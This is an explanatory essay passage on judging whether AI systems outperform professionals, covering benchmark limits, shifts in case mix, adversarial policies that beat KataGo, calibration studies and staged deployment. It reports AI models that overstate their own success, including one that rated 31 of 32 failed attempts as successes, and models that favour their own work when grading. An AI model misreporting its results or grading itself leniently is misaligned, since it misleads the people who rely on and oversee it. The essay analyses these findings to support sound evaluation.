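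The ranking of the models can change as well. The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, behind much older systems. That is three successes in 240 projects, against six for the best agent at launch, so luck could explain the difference. Still, a newer model isn't certain to be better at a particular kind of work.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, but the judge's accuracy on older models didn't carry over to a newer one. The Center had adjusted the judge on four earlier models until it passed about as many projects as people did, roughly 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly.

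One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how that could happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge could find this out only by inspecting the 3D model, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D modeling software.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that an AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham point out that, as on GDPval, the AI gets all the necessary information at the start and doesn't discuss the work with anyone. Real clients change their minds, and freelancers ask them questions and show them drafts. Employees also have to know their company's policies and find the right files among many irrelevant ones.

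The choice of projects narrows the test further. The makers wanted work that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so the benchmark favours multimedia. They excluded projects that involve direct contact with clients, such as tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to appear. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so the low scores are weak evidence about other kinds of remote work, such as answering customers' emails.

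Brand and Burnham expect AIs with higher scores to be more useful, but more as assistants for separate tasks than as replacements for workers. They think people would spend less time doing the tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. This fits what has happened in programming, where developers now produce more code than their colleagues can review. Brand and Burnham may be underestimating AI agents that learn to ask clients good questions, but neither this benchmark nor GDPval would detect that skill.

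### When the mix of cases changes

An AI can also lose its lead when the tasks stay the same but their proportions change. Suppose an insurance company tests an AI against its claims staff. In the test, 90% of the claims are routine and 10% are unusual. After a flood, only 40% are routine. The percentages of correct decisions are:

| Claims | AI | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 85% |
| Unusual | 60% | 80% |
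| Test mix (90% routine) | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| After the flood (40% routine) | 74% | 82% |

The AI wins the test by 7 points and loses by 8 after the flood, although its accuracy on each kind of claim is exactly what it was before. If w is the share of routine claims, the AI's lead in percentage points is

lead = 10w − 20(1 − w) = 30w − 20

The lead is zero when w is two-thirds. The company should therefore prefer the AI when more than two-thirds of its claims are routine, and its staff when fewer are.

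An overall score doesn't show this. A separate score for unusual claims would, but the test may contain too few of them to measure it well. In a test of 200 claims, only 20 would be unusual. A score of 60% on 20 claims has a 95% margin of error of roughly 21 points, so the company couldn't be sure that the AI was worse than its staff on those claims. It would need to test the AI on a higher proportion of unusual claims than it normally receives, then weight the results to match the mix it expects.

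The company could do better than the AI or the staff could alone by giving the AI the routine claims and the staff the unusual ones. After the flood, 86% of decisions would then be correct. But someone has to sort the claims first, and unusual claims that look routine are the most likely to go to the AI by mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the AI keeps its 60% score on unusual claims. If the flood brings a kind of claim that wasn't in the test, the score could be higher or lower, and changing the weights won't show which.

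### Go programs with a hidden weakness

Sometimes an opponent deliberately looks for the unusual cases. By 2022 KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was far stronger than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength.

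The attacking program was not a better Go player than KataGo, since even amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer.

Attempts to repair the weakness only partly succeeded. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested versions of KataGo released up to May 2024 that had trained against the strategy. One version never lost to the original attacker, but after a little more training, the attacker beat it in 92% of games. The researchers also put one program through nine rounds of attack and repair, and trained another with a different neural network design. Each lost most of its games against at least one newly trained opponent, usually to another version of the same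 trick.

KataGo was better than professionals at ordinary Go, and few ordinary games would have exposed the weakness. But being better on average does not guarantee good performance in the worst case. The worst case matters much more for an AI that approves insurance claims than for one that sorts holiday photographs, because a fraudster who finds a false claim that gets approved can submit a hundred more like it.

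### How people guess what else an AI can do

Most people who use an AI will never see test results for everything they want it to do, so they try a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They describe the guesses with a "human generalization function", which relates what people have seen an AI get right or wrong to what they expect from it on other questions.

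The researchers ran an online survey. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, literature and arithmetic.

In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't revise their estimates. That is often sensible, since an answer about a television comedy is poor evidence about arithmetic. The full survey therefore focused on pairs more likely to change people's minds. A statistical model trained on the results predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

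People can misjudge an AI when they expect it to have the same combinations of abilities as a person. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the weaker model fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. But a user who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem trusts it with all mathematics, including single-variable calculus, where it gets every question wrong.

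Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the stronger one gives 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, as it might in engineering, the user is better off with the weaker model, even though the stronger one can answer every question the weaker one can and more.

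To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For one question, the score is

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimate that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone with α = 1 would use the model whenever its chance of being right seemed to be at least 50%. Someone with α = 99 would insist on 99%. The researchers then averaged the scores and put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

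GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds, but the worst at 99%, where it scored 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored highest there, at 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions that the model gets wrong. The figures imply that people's confidence on those questions averaged a little over 60% for both models, and was only a percentage point or two higher for GPT-4.

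There is only weak evidence that stronger models mislead cautious users more. The difference is small, and the researchers estimated people's expectations with a statistical model trained on their survey, not by watching people use GPT-4. The AI models also date from around 2023, and users may have learned since where AI tends to fail.

The more general finding, that people's expectations can be badly wrong, doesn't depend on that small difference. In one example, Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a football player would be in after several swaps. People who saw the answer became more confident that it would get a nearly identical question right, but it didn't. A user would have had little reason to expect the mistake, because a person who could solve the first puzzle could almost certainly solve the second.

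## Weighing what the AI says about itself

A user can ask an AI what else it can do instead of guessing from a few answers. Most chatbots will give an opinion on whether they are better than a doctor or a programmer. How useful that opinion is depends on whether the AI would have answered differently if the truth were different.

### When a claim counts as evidence

A claim is evidence only to the extent that the AI is likelier to make it when it is true than when it is false. Let H be the hypothesis that an AI is better than professionals at some job, and C the event that it says so. Bayes' rule gives the belief a reader should have in H after hearing the claim:

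P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / [P(C | H) × P(H) + P(C | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose the test results leave a reader 30% confident that the AI is better than humans. Suppose also that AIs that really are better say so 90% of the time, and AIs that aren't say so 70% of the time. After the AI claims to be better, the reader's confidence should be 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.36, an increase of less than six percentage points.

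With these rates, a denial would be more informative. Only 10% of the better AIs would deny being better, compared with 30% of the others, so a denial would lower the reader's belief from 0.3 to 0.125. But if a developer trains its AI always to answer that human experts know best, a denial shouldn't change the reader's belief either.

Nobody knows the real rates, but there is reason to doubt they differ much, because a model may not even have reliable information about which model it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the leading question "Which version of Claude are you?" Both answered that they were Claude 2.0. A model that gets its own name wrong is a poor source on how it compares with doctors. If it cites a published test, the reader can look up the test and treat that as the evidence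 instead of the model's claim.

### Forecasts on particular tasks

It is easier to check whether an AI can predict its own success on a particular task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments on this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025).

In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, meaning its average estimate was higher than the share of tasks it solved. Most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

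An AI can be good at distinguishing the tasks it will solve from those it will fail without being well calibrated, and vice versa. A well-calibrated AI's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success, so it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. Suppose an AI gives 95% to every task it goes on to solve and 85% to every task it fails. Its forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, but if it solves half the tasks, its average forecast of 90% is 40 points too high.

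Newer and larger models weren't generally better at either skill. The Claude models were a partial exception, since the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to separate the two groups better.

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tied the forecasts to hypothetical money. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract, and it saw the results of the ones it accepted. The researchers chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. On average, accepting every contract would earn nothing, and perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

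If p is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting a contract is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars. At a forecast of 80%, the expected profit is 60 cents. If the real chance is 40%, the model will lose 20 cents on average. The models' decisions mostly made sense given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high.

Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly zero profit. Even after eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

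In the third experiment, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified and updated their forecasts after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem. The benchmark's faulty tests reject some correct solutions, which probably makes the models look more overconfident than they are.

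People misjudge their own abilities too. Barkan and colleagues cite research on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which models' forecasts were typically at least as accurate as people's. So an AI's overconfidence is no reason to take a human expert's confidence at face value.

### Newer results on terminal tasks

Results from October 2026 show the same problem in newer models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on terminal tasks, in which an AI types commands to do jobs such as setting up a server or repairing software. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models that anyone can download, while Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small enough to run on a personal device. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone.

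Overconfidence ranged from 13 to 41 percentage points. Adding it to each model's actual success rate gives the average forecast:

| Model | TBLite: solved | TBLite: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

A buyer who chose between the two small models by their forecasts would pick Qwen, which solved fewer tasks on both benchmarks.

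On one task, GLM and Qwen both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another task, Qwen estimated its chance at 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but when reviewing its work afterwards, it rated 31 of the attempts as successes. The researchers picked these tasks as illustrations, so the gaps between the models' self-ratings and their results are presumably smaller on most tasks.

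Suvarna and colleagues also report Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Anyone can get 0.25 by always forecasting 50%. On TBLite, the small models did worse, scoring between 0.30 and 0.40, while GLM scored 0.21. Someone who knew from earlier tests that GLM solves about 73% of such tasks could score about 0.20 (0.73 × 0.27) by forecasting 73% every time. GLM's average success rate was therefore at least as good a guide as its own forecasts for individual tasks.

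GLM was the least overconfident of the three as well as the most capable, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Models that favour themselves

Besides overrating itself in general, a model may favour itself over a particular rival. Lehr and colleagues tested for this in 72 experiments with eight models. In the main task, a model received a list of good and bad words and had to write either its own name or a rival's beside each. A model with no preference would match its own name with good words, and its rival's with bad ones, about half the time.

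On its public website, GPT-4o made the self-favouring choice 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the developers' interface, where nothing in the instructions tells the model its name, the preference disappeared. The researchers then added one line to the instructions:

| Identity given to GPT-4o | GPT favoured over Claude | GPT favoured over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 53% |
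| ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| The rival model | 0.4% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o's abilities were the same in every row. Only the label changed, and the praise changed with it. Such praise is not evidence of quality, because the model would give it whether or not it was deserved.

These experiments compare models with rival models, so they don't show that an AI would favour itself over a person. Matching words with names is also very different from judging work, although Lehr and colleagues report similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

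*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) compared models' judgements with known correct answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts, then judged pairs of answers, including their own. The researchers kept the pairs in which only one answer was right. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but its answer was correct in 66%. The researchers calculated the 73% figure from the model's verdicts; the model never stated it. The weaker models underrated themselves.

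Some of a model's preference for its own answers is hard to call bias, because a model that misread the text when it answered may misread it again when it judges. But style also affects the preference. When the researchers replaced two words in a model's answer with synonyms, the model became less likely to prefer its own wrong answers. A company that wants to compare an AI's work with an employee's should therefore have someone other than the AI do the grading.

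### A guessing game against people

One study seems to show models claiming to be better than humans. It uses a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is about 22. Players who reason perfectly, and expect everyone else to do the same, pick 0.

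Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play a guessing game against humans, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you". The opponents existed only in the instructions. Of these models, 21 guessed higher against humans than against other AIs, with median guesses of 20 and 0. Kim concludes that these models consider themselves more rational than people.

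But a higher guess against humans may be correct. According to Kim, people usually guess around 22 to 33. If the average human guess is 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who guesses 0 will probably lose. A human game theorist would also guess higher against the public than against other game theorists. The higher guess is a prediction about how people play one game, and it isn't evidence of who is better at law or medicine.

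The guess of 0 against other AIs is easier to fault. Some models guessed much higher, and GPT-3.5 typically chose 50. If all 28 models had played each other with their typical guesses, the average would have been about 9 and the winning number about 6. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is weak. The median difference between guesses against "other AI models" and "AI models like you" was 0, and the average difference was about one point.

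### Five ways to judge an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records. A reader can use all five when an AI contradicts a human professional.

Sometimes a novice can check each step of an argument, and then it doesn't matter who made it. More often, the novice can only see which side argues better. Goldman thinks arguing better is some evidence of expertise, for instance when one expert answers every objection and the other can't. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, because a trained debater can produce them without knowing the subject. Language models answer quickly and smoothly even when they are wrong, so their fluency is very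 weak evidence of expertise.

Agreement between experts can be strong evidence, but only if they could have disagreed. Suppose an AI labels a contract clause enforceable, and it gives that label to 80% of enforceable clauses and 20% of unenforceable ones. A reader who first thought the clause had a 30% chance of being enforceable should now be about 63% confident. If a second AI is equally accurate, makes its mistakes independently and agrees, the reader's confidence should rise to about 87%.

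Now suppose the second AI agrees with the first 95% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong. The reader should stay at 63%. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. If X is the first expert and Y the second, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees | X makes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X makes the claim and it is false)

Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so the odds don't change. If Y agreed 95% of the time when X was right and 80% when X was wrong, the reader's confidence would rise only to about 67%.

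Y doesn't have to copy X for this to happen, because both may have picked up the same mistake from a third source. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text. In Ren and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 struggled with many of the same tasks. They may not have given the same wrong answers, but the overlap is a reason to doubt that their mistakes are independent. Five similar chatbots that agree may be little better evidence than one. A lawyer who looks up the cases would give a better second opinion, because the lawyer could find an error that all five chatbots had made.

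Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the field's methods and basic facts. An AI's pass on a test like the bar exam is a weaker credential than a person's. An evaluation by an independent laboratory that knows how AI systems fail would be more useful.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The two groups may have studied different drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. When an AI praises itself, the company that trained it profits, even though the AI earns nothing.

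Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence, because a novice can often check an expert's answer later even if they couldn't have worked it out themselves. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but when the day comes, anyone in the right place can see whether the astronomer was right. An AI can build a track record the same way, by giving answers before anyone knows the results.

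### Experts outside their own field

An expert's track record in one field can make people too confident in what the expert says about another. Ballantyne (2018) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers ran trials and didn't find the benefits he had promised.

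Ballantyne says an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An outsider may reply that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills transfer. Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom work, though he accepts that skills can transfer. In one experiment he describes, boys shot at a target under water. When the researchers changed the depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster. The principle applied at both depths. But Ballantyne also discusses research on why people often wrongly think their skills have transferred, so an expert's confidence is poor evidence of transfer.

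Suppose a language model with an excellent record in mathematics gives a confident verdict on vitamin C and cancer. Its training, unlike Pauling's, probably included a lot of medical research, so it could be an expert in both fields. But neither its mathematical record nor its confidence shows that it can weigh clinical trials. People could see that Pauling was a chemist, whereas a chatbot answers questions about algebra and cancer in the same window and the same tone, so its user may not notice that it has moved outside its tested domain.

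Ignoring every outsider would be a mistake. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they also need to know when to defer and to whom. Researchers could test an AI for this by checking whether it gives proper weight to specialists' views on questions where the specialists know more. Ballantyne himself objects more to holding confident opinions in another field than to investigating it. A doctor could reasonably treat the AI's verdict as a reason to read the trials, but not to change a prescription.

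### What developers say

Developers' claims need the same scrutiny, because developers have an interest in the answer and usually choose which results to publish. Selective publication can make even a real result almost useless as evidence.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of beating people on any given benchmark if it is better at the work in general, and a 10% chance if it isn't. A reader starts out 30% confident that it is better. If the developer names one benchmark in advance and the model wins, the reader should become 72% confident. But suppose the developer runs 20 benchmarks and announces only that the model won one. A model that isn't better still has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of winning at least one, and a better model is almost certain to. The announcement should therefore raise the reader's confidence only to about 33%.

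This assumes that the 20 results are independent. Real benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes an isolated lucky win less likely, so the announcement would be somewhat stronger evidence. A reader should still ask which results are missing, such as a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. The omission may have an innocent reason, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. A result that goes against the developer's interest is more convincing. In the first GDPval ranking, for example, OpenAI placed a rival's model first.

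In one case, US regulators treated a claim of professional-level performance as needing evidence. DoNotPay sold a subscription service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked at the level of a human lawyer. The complaint also alleged that DoNotPay had not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of its legal features (FTC, 2025).

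The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 14 January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer or any other professional without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. The order normally lasts 20 years. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

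The FTC called two of DoNotPay's claims false or misleading, including one that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only an email address. But it called the human-lawyer claim unsubstantiated, and faulted DoNotPay for making the comparison without testing it. So the case doesn't show that the service was worse than a lawyer.

The FTC has since cancelled an order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that it did so in December 2025, after the government told it to review orders that might hold back AI. The FTC objected to condemning a technology just because people might misuse it. That objection doesn't obviously apply to the DoNotPay case, which concerned the company's own advertising.

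### When self-assessment is useful

An AI's confidence becomes useful once someone has measured its calibration on similar tasks. Suppose a company asks an AI to assign 400 old invoices to the right expense categories and to say how confident it is about each. An accountant then checks them all:

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 250 | 240 (96%) |
| 80% to 94% | 100 | 70 (70%) |
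| Below 80% | 50 | 15 (30%) |

The AI is overconfident in the middle group, but the company now knows by how much. It can accept the answers in the top group and have the accountant check the rest. In a similar batch of 400 invoices, the accountant would review 150, and about ten mistakes would get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes cost, but this is one of the safer ways to cut the review time that uses up so much of AI's advantage in speed.

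The measurement applies only to that model, on that kind of task, with the question asked the same way. The company can't use figures from another model, since stated confidence was 88% for both GLM and Qwen, and only one of them could do the task. It should also measure again if the work gets harder, because all three models in the terminal experiments lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but not by enough. It should check confidence after the work separately, because several models became more overconfident as they worked.

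Even a perfectly calibrated AI may be worse than a person at a task. If it predicts a 70% chance of categorising each invoice correctly and gets 70% of them right, its forecast is accurate, but a bookkeeper who gets 98% of the same invoices right is better at the job.

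## Gathering evidence for reliance outside the tested domain

A company can test an AI on almost any job, just as it can check the AI's answers on its own invoices. The company first describes the work, lists how it differs from the published test, and decides how many errors it can tolerate. It then tries the AI on a fresh sample of the work and compares the results with those of the people who would otherwise do it, without knowing which are which. It extends the AI's use in stages, with a rule for when to stop.

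Suppose an importer of household goods wants an AI to assign customs codes, which determine how much duty the importer pays. The AI has beaten licensed customs brokers on a benchmark of 500 product descriptions. The importer receives 3,000 shipments a month and pays a broker $5 to classify each one.

### Comparing the two domains

The importer should start from its records, because people who describe their work from memory tend to describe the typical case. A few hundred past shipments would show what information arrives, in what form, and what the broker does when some of it is missing. The comparison might look like this:

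| | Benchmark | Importer's shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Full sentences in English | Abbreviated invoices, some in Chinese |
| Missing information | None | Often the material |
| Goods | All kinds | Mostly kitchenware and lamps, with new lines each season |
| Rules | One year's tariff | A tariff that changes during the year |

Each row is a reason why the AI's success might not carry over, and therefore something for the importer to include in its own test. Some differences could help the AI, since a narrow range of goods may be easier than a wide one. Missing information is more worrying, because a broker who doesn't know whether a pan is steel or aluminium can phone the supplier, while an AI that sees only the invoice has to guess or say that it can't tell.

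### How reliable the AI has to be

Let p be the chance that the AI's answer is right, G the gain from acting on a right answer, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting on the answer is worthwhile if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (L + G)

If L is 99 and G is 1, p has to exceed 0.99.

Doctors have used thresholds like this for decades. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, apply the same formula to deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, which they note varies between clinicians and between patients. Two companies with the same test results could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to rely on the AI.

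Suppose a wrong code costs the importer $500 in fines and delays. Using the AI saves the broker's $5 fee either way, so the importer gains $5 if the code is right and loses $495 if it is wrong. The threshold is 495/500, or 0.99. If a wrong code cost $1,000, the threshold would be 0.995, so the importer needs at least a rough idea of what a wrong code costs.

This calculation assumes the broker never makes mistakes. If the broker gets 2% of codes wrong, each shipment costs the importer the $5 fee plus an average of $10 for mistakes, or $15. The AI's mistakes cost an average of $500 times its error rate per shipment, so, ignoring the AI's price, it costs less than the broker if it gets fewer than 3% of codes wrong.

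*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) lets doctors choose between treating, not treating, and running a further test first. Similarly, a company can often have someone check the AI's answer. If the broker could check a code for $2 and always caught mistakes, checking would be worthwhile whenever the AI's error rate was above 2/500, or 0.4%. A cheap, reliable check therefore raises the standard an AI must meet before its answers should go unchecked. In the rest of this example, checking a code takes as long as assigning it, so the limit stays at 3%.

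An AI can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that benchmarks instruct models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 99 points when t is 0.99.

Suppose one model answers all 1,000 questions on such a test and gets 980 right. It scores 980 − 20 × 99, or −1,000. Another answers only 700 and gets 699 right, so it scores 699 − 99, or 600. An ordinary benchmark would put the first model far ahead, by 98% to 69.9%, but a company that loses a lot from each mistake should prefer the second.

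### How many cases a test needs

The importer should take a random sample of recent shipments, ideally from after the AI's training ended. It also needs a reliable way to decide which codes are right, such as having two senior brokers classify the goods without seeing the AI's answers. It should add extra shipments of rare kinds and score them separately, because an AI's lead can disappear when the mix of cases changes, as it did for the insurance company after the flood.

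If an AI makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. An AI with error rate e has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes in n trials. That chance is about 5% when e is 3/n, and lower for higher error rates. The upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3% after 100 trials without a mistake, 1% after 300, and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000.

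*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom claimed that none of their patients had died or even had complications after keyhole operations. A surgeon with no complications in 60 operations could rule out only a complication rate above 5%.

Insisting on a perfect record can mean rejecting a good AI. An AI with a 1% error rate, well within the importer's 3% limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a mistake. A larger test can allow a few mistakes. Eight or fewer in 500 trials is also evidence that the error rate is below 3%, and the same AI would pass this test about 93% of the time. But the importer has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps testing until the results look good, it may accept an AI whose error rate is above the limit.

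The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use it to compare options may mix methods and reach incoherent conclusions. Suppose the AI makes no mistakes in 100 trials, while the broker's records show 20 mistakes in 1,000. Someone who compared the AI's limit of 3% with the broker's average of 2% would think the broker had done better.

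These limits apply only to the domain the importer sampled. Thirty thousand correctly coded pans and lamps put no limit on the error rate for medical devices. The trials also have to be independent. If 300 shipments contain only ten different products, and the AI always gives the same product the same code, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. A new version of the model may have a different error rate, so the importer should repeat the test after an update.

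### Comparing the AI with the broker

To find out whether the AI is better than the broker, not just good enough to use, the importer has to measure both. It should give them the same shipments, put their answers in the same format, and not tell the graders who gave each answer. The broker should be free to phone suppliers as usual, because the importer is choosing between the AI and a broker who can make those calls.

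This takes many more cases. If the two error rates are e₁ and e₂, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)] / (e₁ − e₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. Showing that an AI with a 1% error rate is better than a broker with a 2% error rate takes about 2,300 cases per group. Rates of 5% and 10% require about 430 per group, and rates of 0.1% and 0.2% require about 23,500.

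Testing the AI and the broker on the same shipments can reduce the number needed. About 800 shared shipments are enough if the AI makes mistakes only on those the broker also gets wrong, but sharing hardly helps if their mistakes are unrelated. Either way, after a few hundred cases the importer may have good reason to use the AI and still be unable to say that it is better than the broker.

If the broker will work with the AI, the importer should test them together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) suggests screening candidates with quick tests of the AI alone, then refining the design with simulated human partners, and finally testing with real people before deployment. It cites research in which maximising an AI's own accuracy made the human–AI team less effective, because people struggled to predict how a more complex model would behave.

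### Extending use in stages

Even a good test may miss problems that appear only in daily use, so it makes sense to start the AI on work where mistakes do little harm or someone will catch them. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI can renew drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, but it can't issue new prescriptions, handle controlled substances or change treatment plans.

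Utah's pilot program for AI prescription renewals expands in three phases. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, while the system passes complex cases to clinicians. Doctronic must also send monthly reports on the renewal requests and the supervising physician's decisions, according to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems.

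Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the early results. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians may sometimes have been wrong, and two physicians might disagree with each other just as often, so the remaining 9% isn't an error rate. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

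Even if the AI had made no errors, the results from 250 patients would support only an error rate below 1.2%, and those from all 1,250 patients would support only one below 0.24%. If one harmful renewal in 1,000 is too many, the two reviewed phases are too small to show that the AI is safe enough.

For the first month, the importer could have the AI code every shipment, but only the broker's codes would go to customs. The importer could then let the AI handle cheap kitchenware and add other goods one type at a time. At every stage, the broker would check 300 randomly chosen shipments a month. Random checks are needed because complaints from customs would reveal only the mistakes that customs noticed.

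The importer also needs a rule for stopping. Suppose it decides to stop if the broker finds eight or more mistakes among the 300. If the AI's error rate is 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% a month, or about one false alarm every seven years. If the rate rises to 4%, the importer has about a 91% chance of stopping in the first month. It should set this threshold before it starts, because once eight mistakes have been found, somebody will usually have a plausible reason not to count two of them.

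### Predicting success in advance

A random sample of kitchenware shows how often the AI gets kitchenware right, but not how well it will do when the importer starts selling garden tools. A stronger test of whether its success carries over is to write down predictions of which new tasks the AI will pass and which it will fail before running it. Someone whose predictions keep proving correct on unfamiliar tasks probably understands what the AI's success depends on.

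The predictions have to include which cases the AI will get wrong. Suppose the AI codes 180 of 200 garden tools correctly. A manager who predicted success every time would be right 90% of the time without knowing where the AI fails. The broker flags 30 tools as likely failures, and the AI gets 18 of those wrong but only two of the other 170. The broker's predictions are right 93% of the time, barely better than the manager's. But the importer can now stop giving the flagged kinds of tool to the AI, which has an error rate of about 1% on the rest. The importer would need more than 170 cases to be confident that this rate is below 3%.

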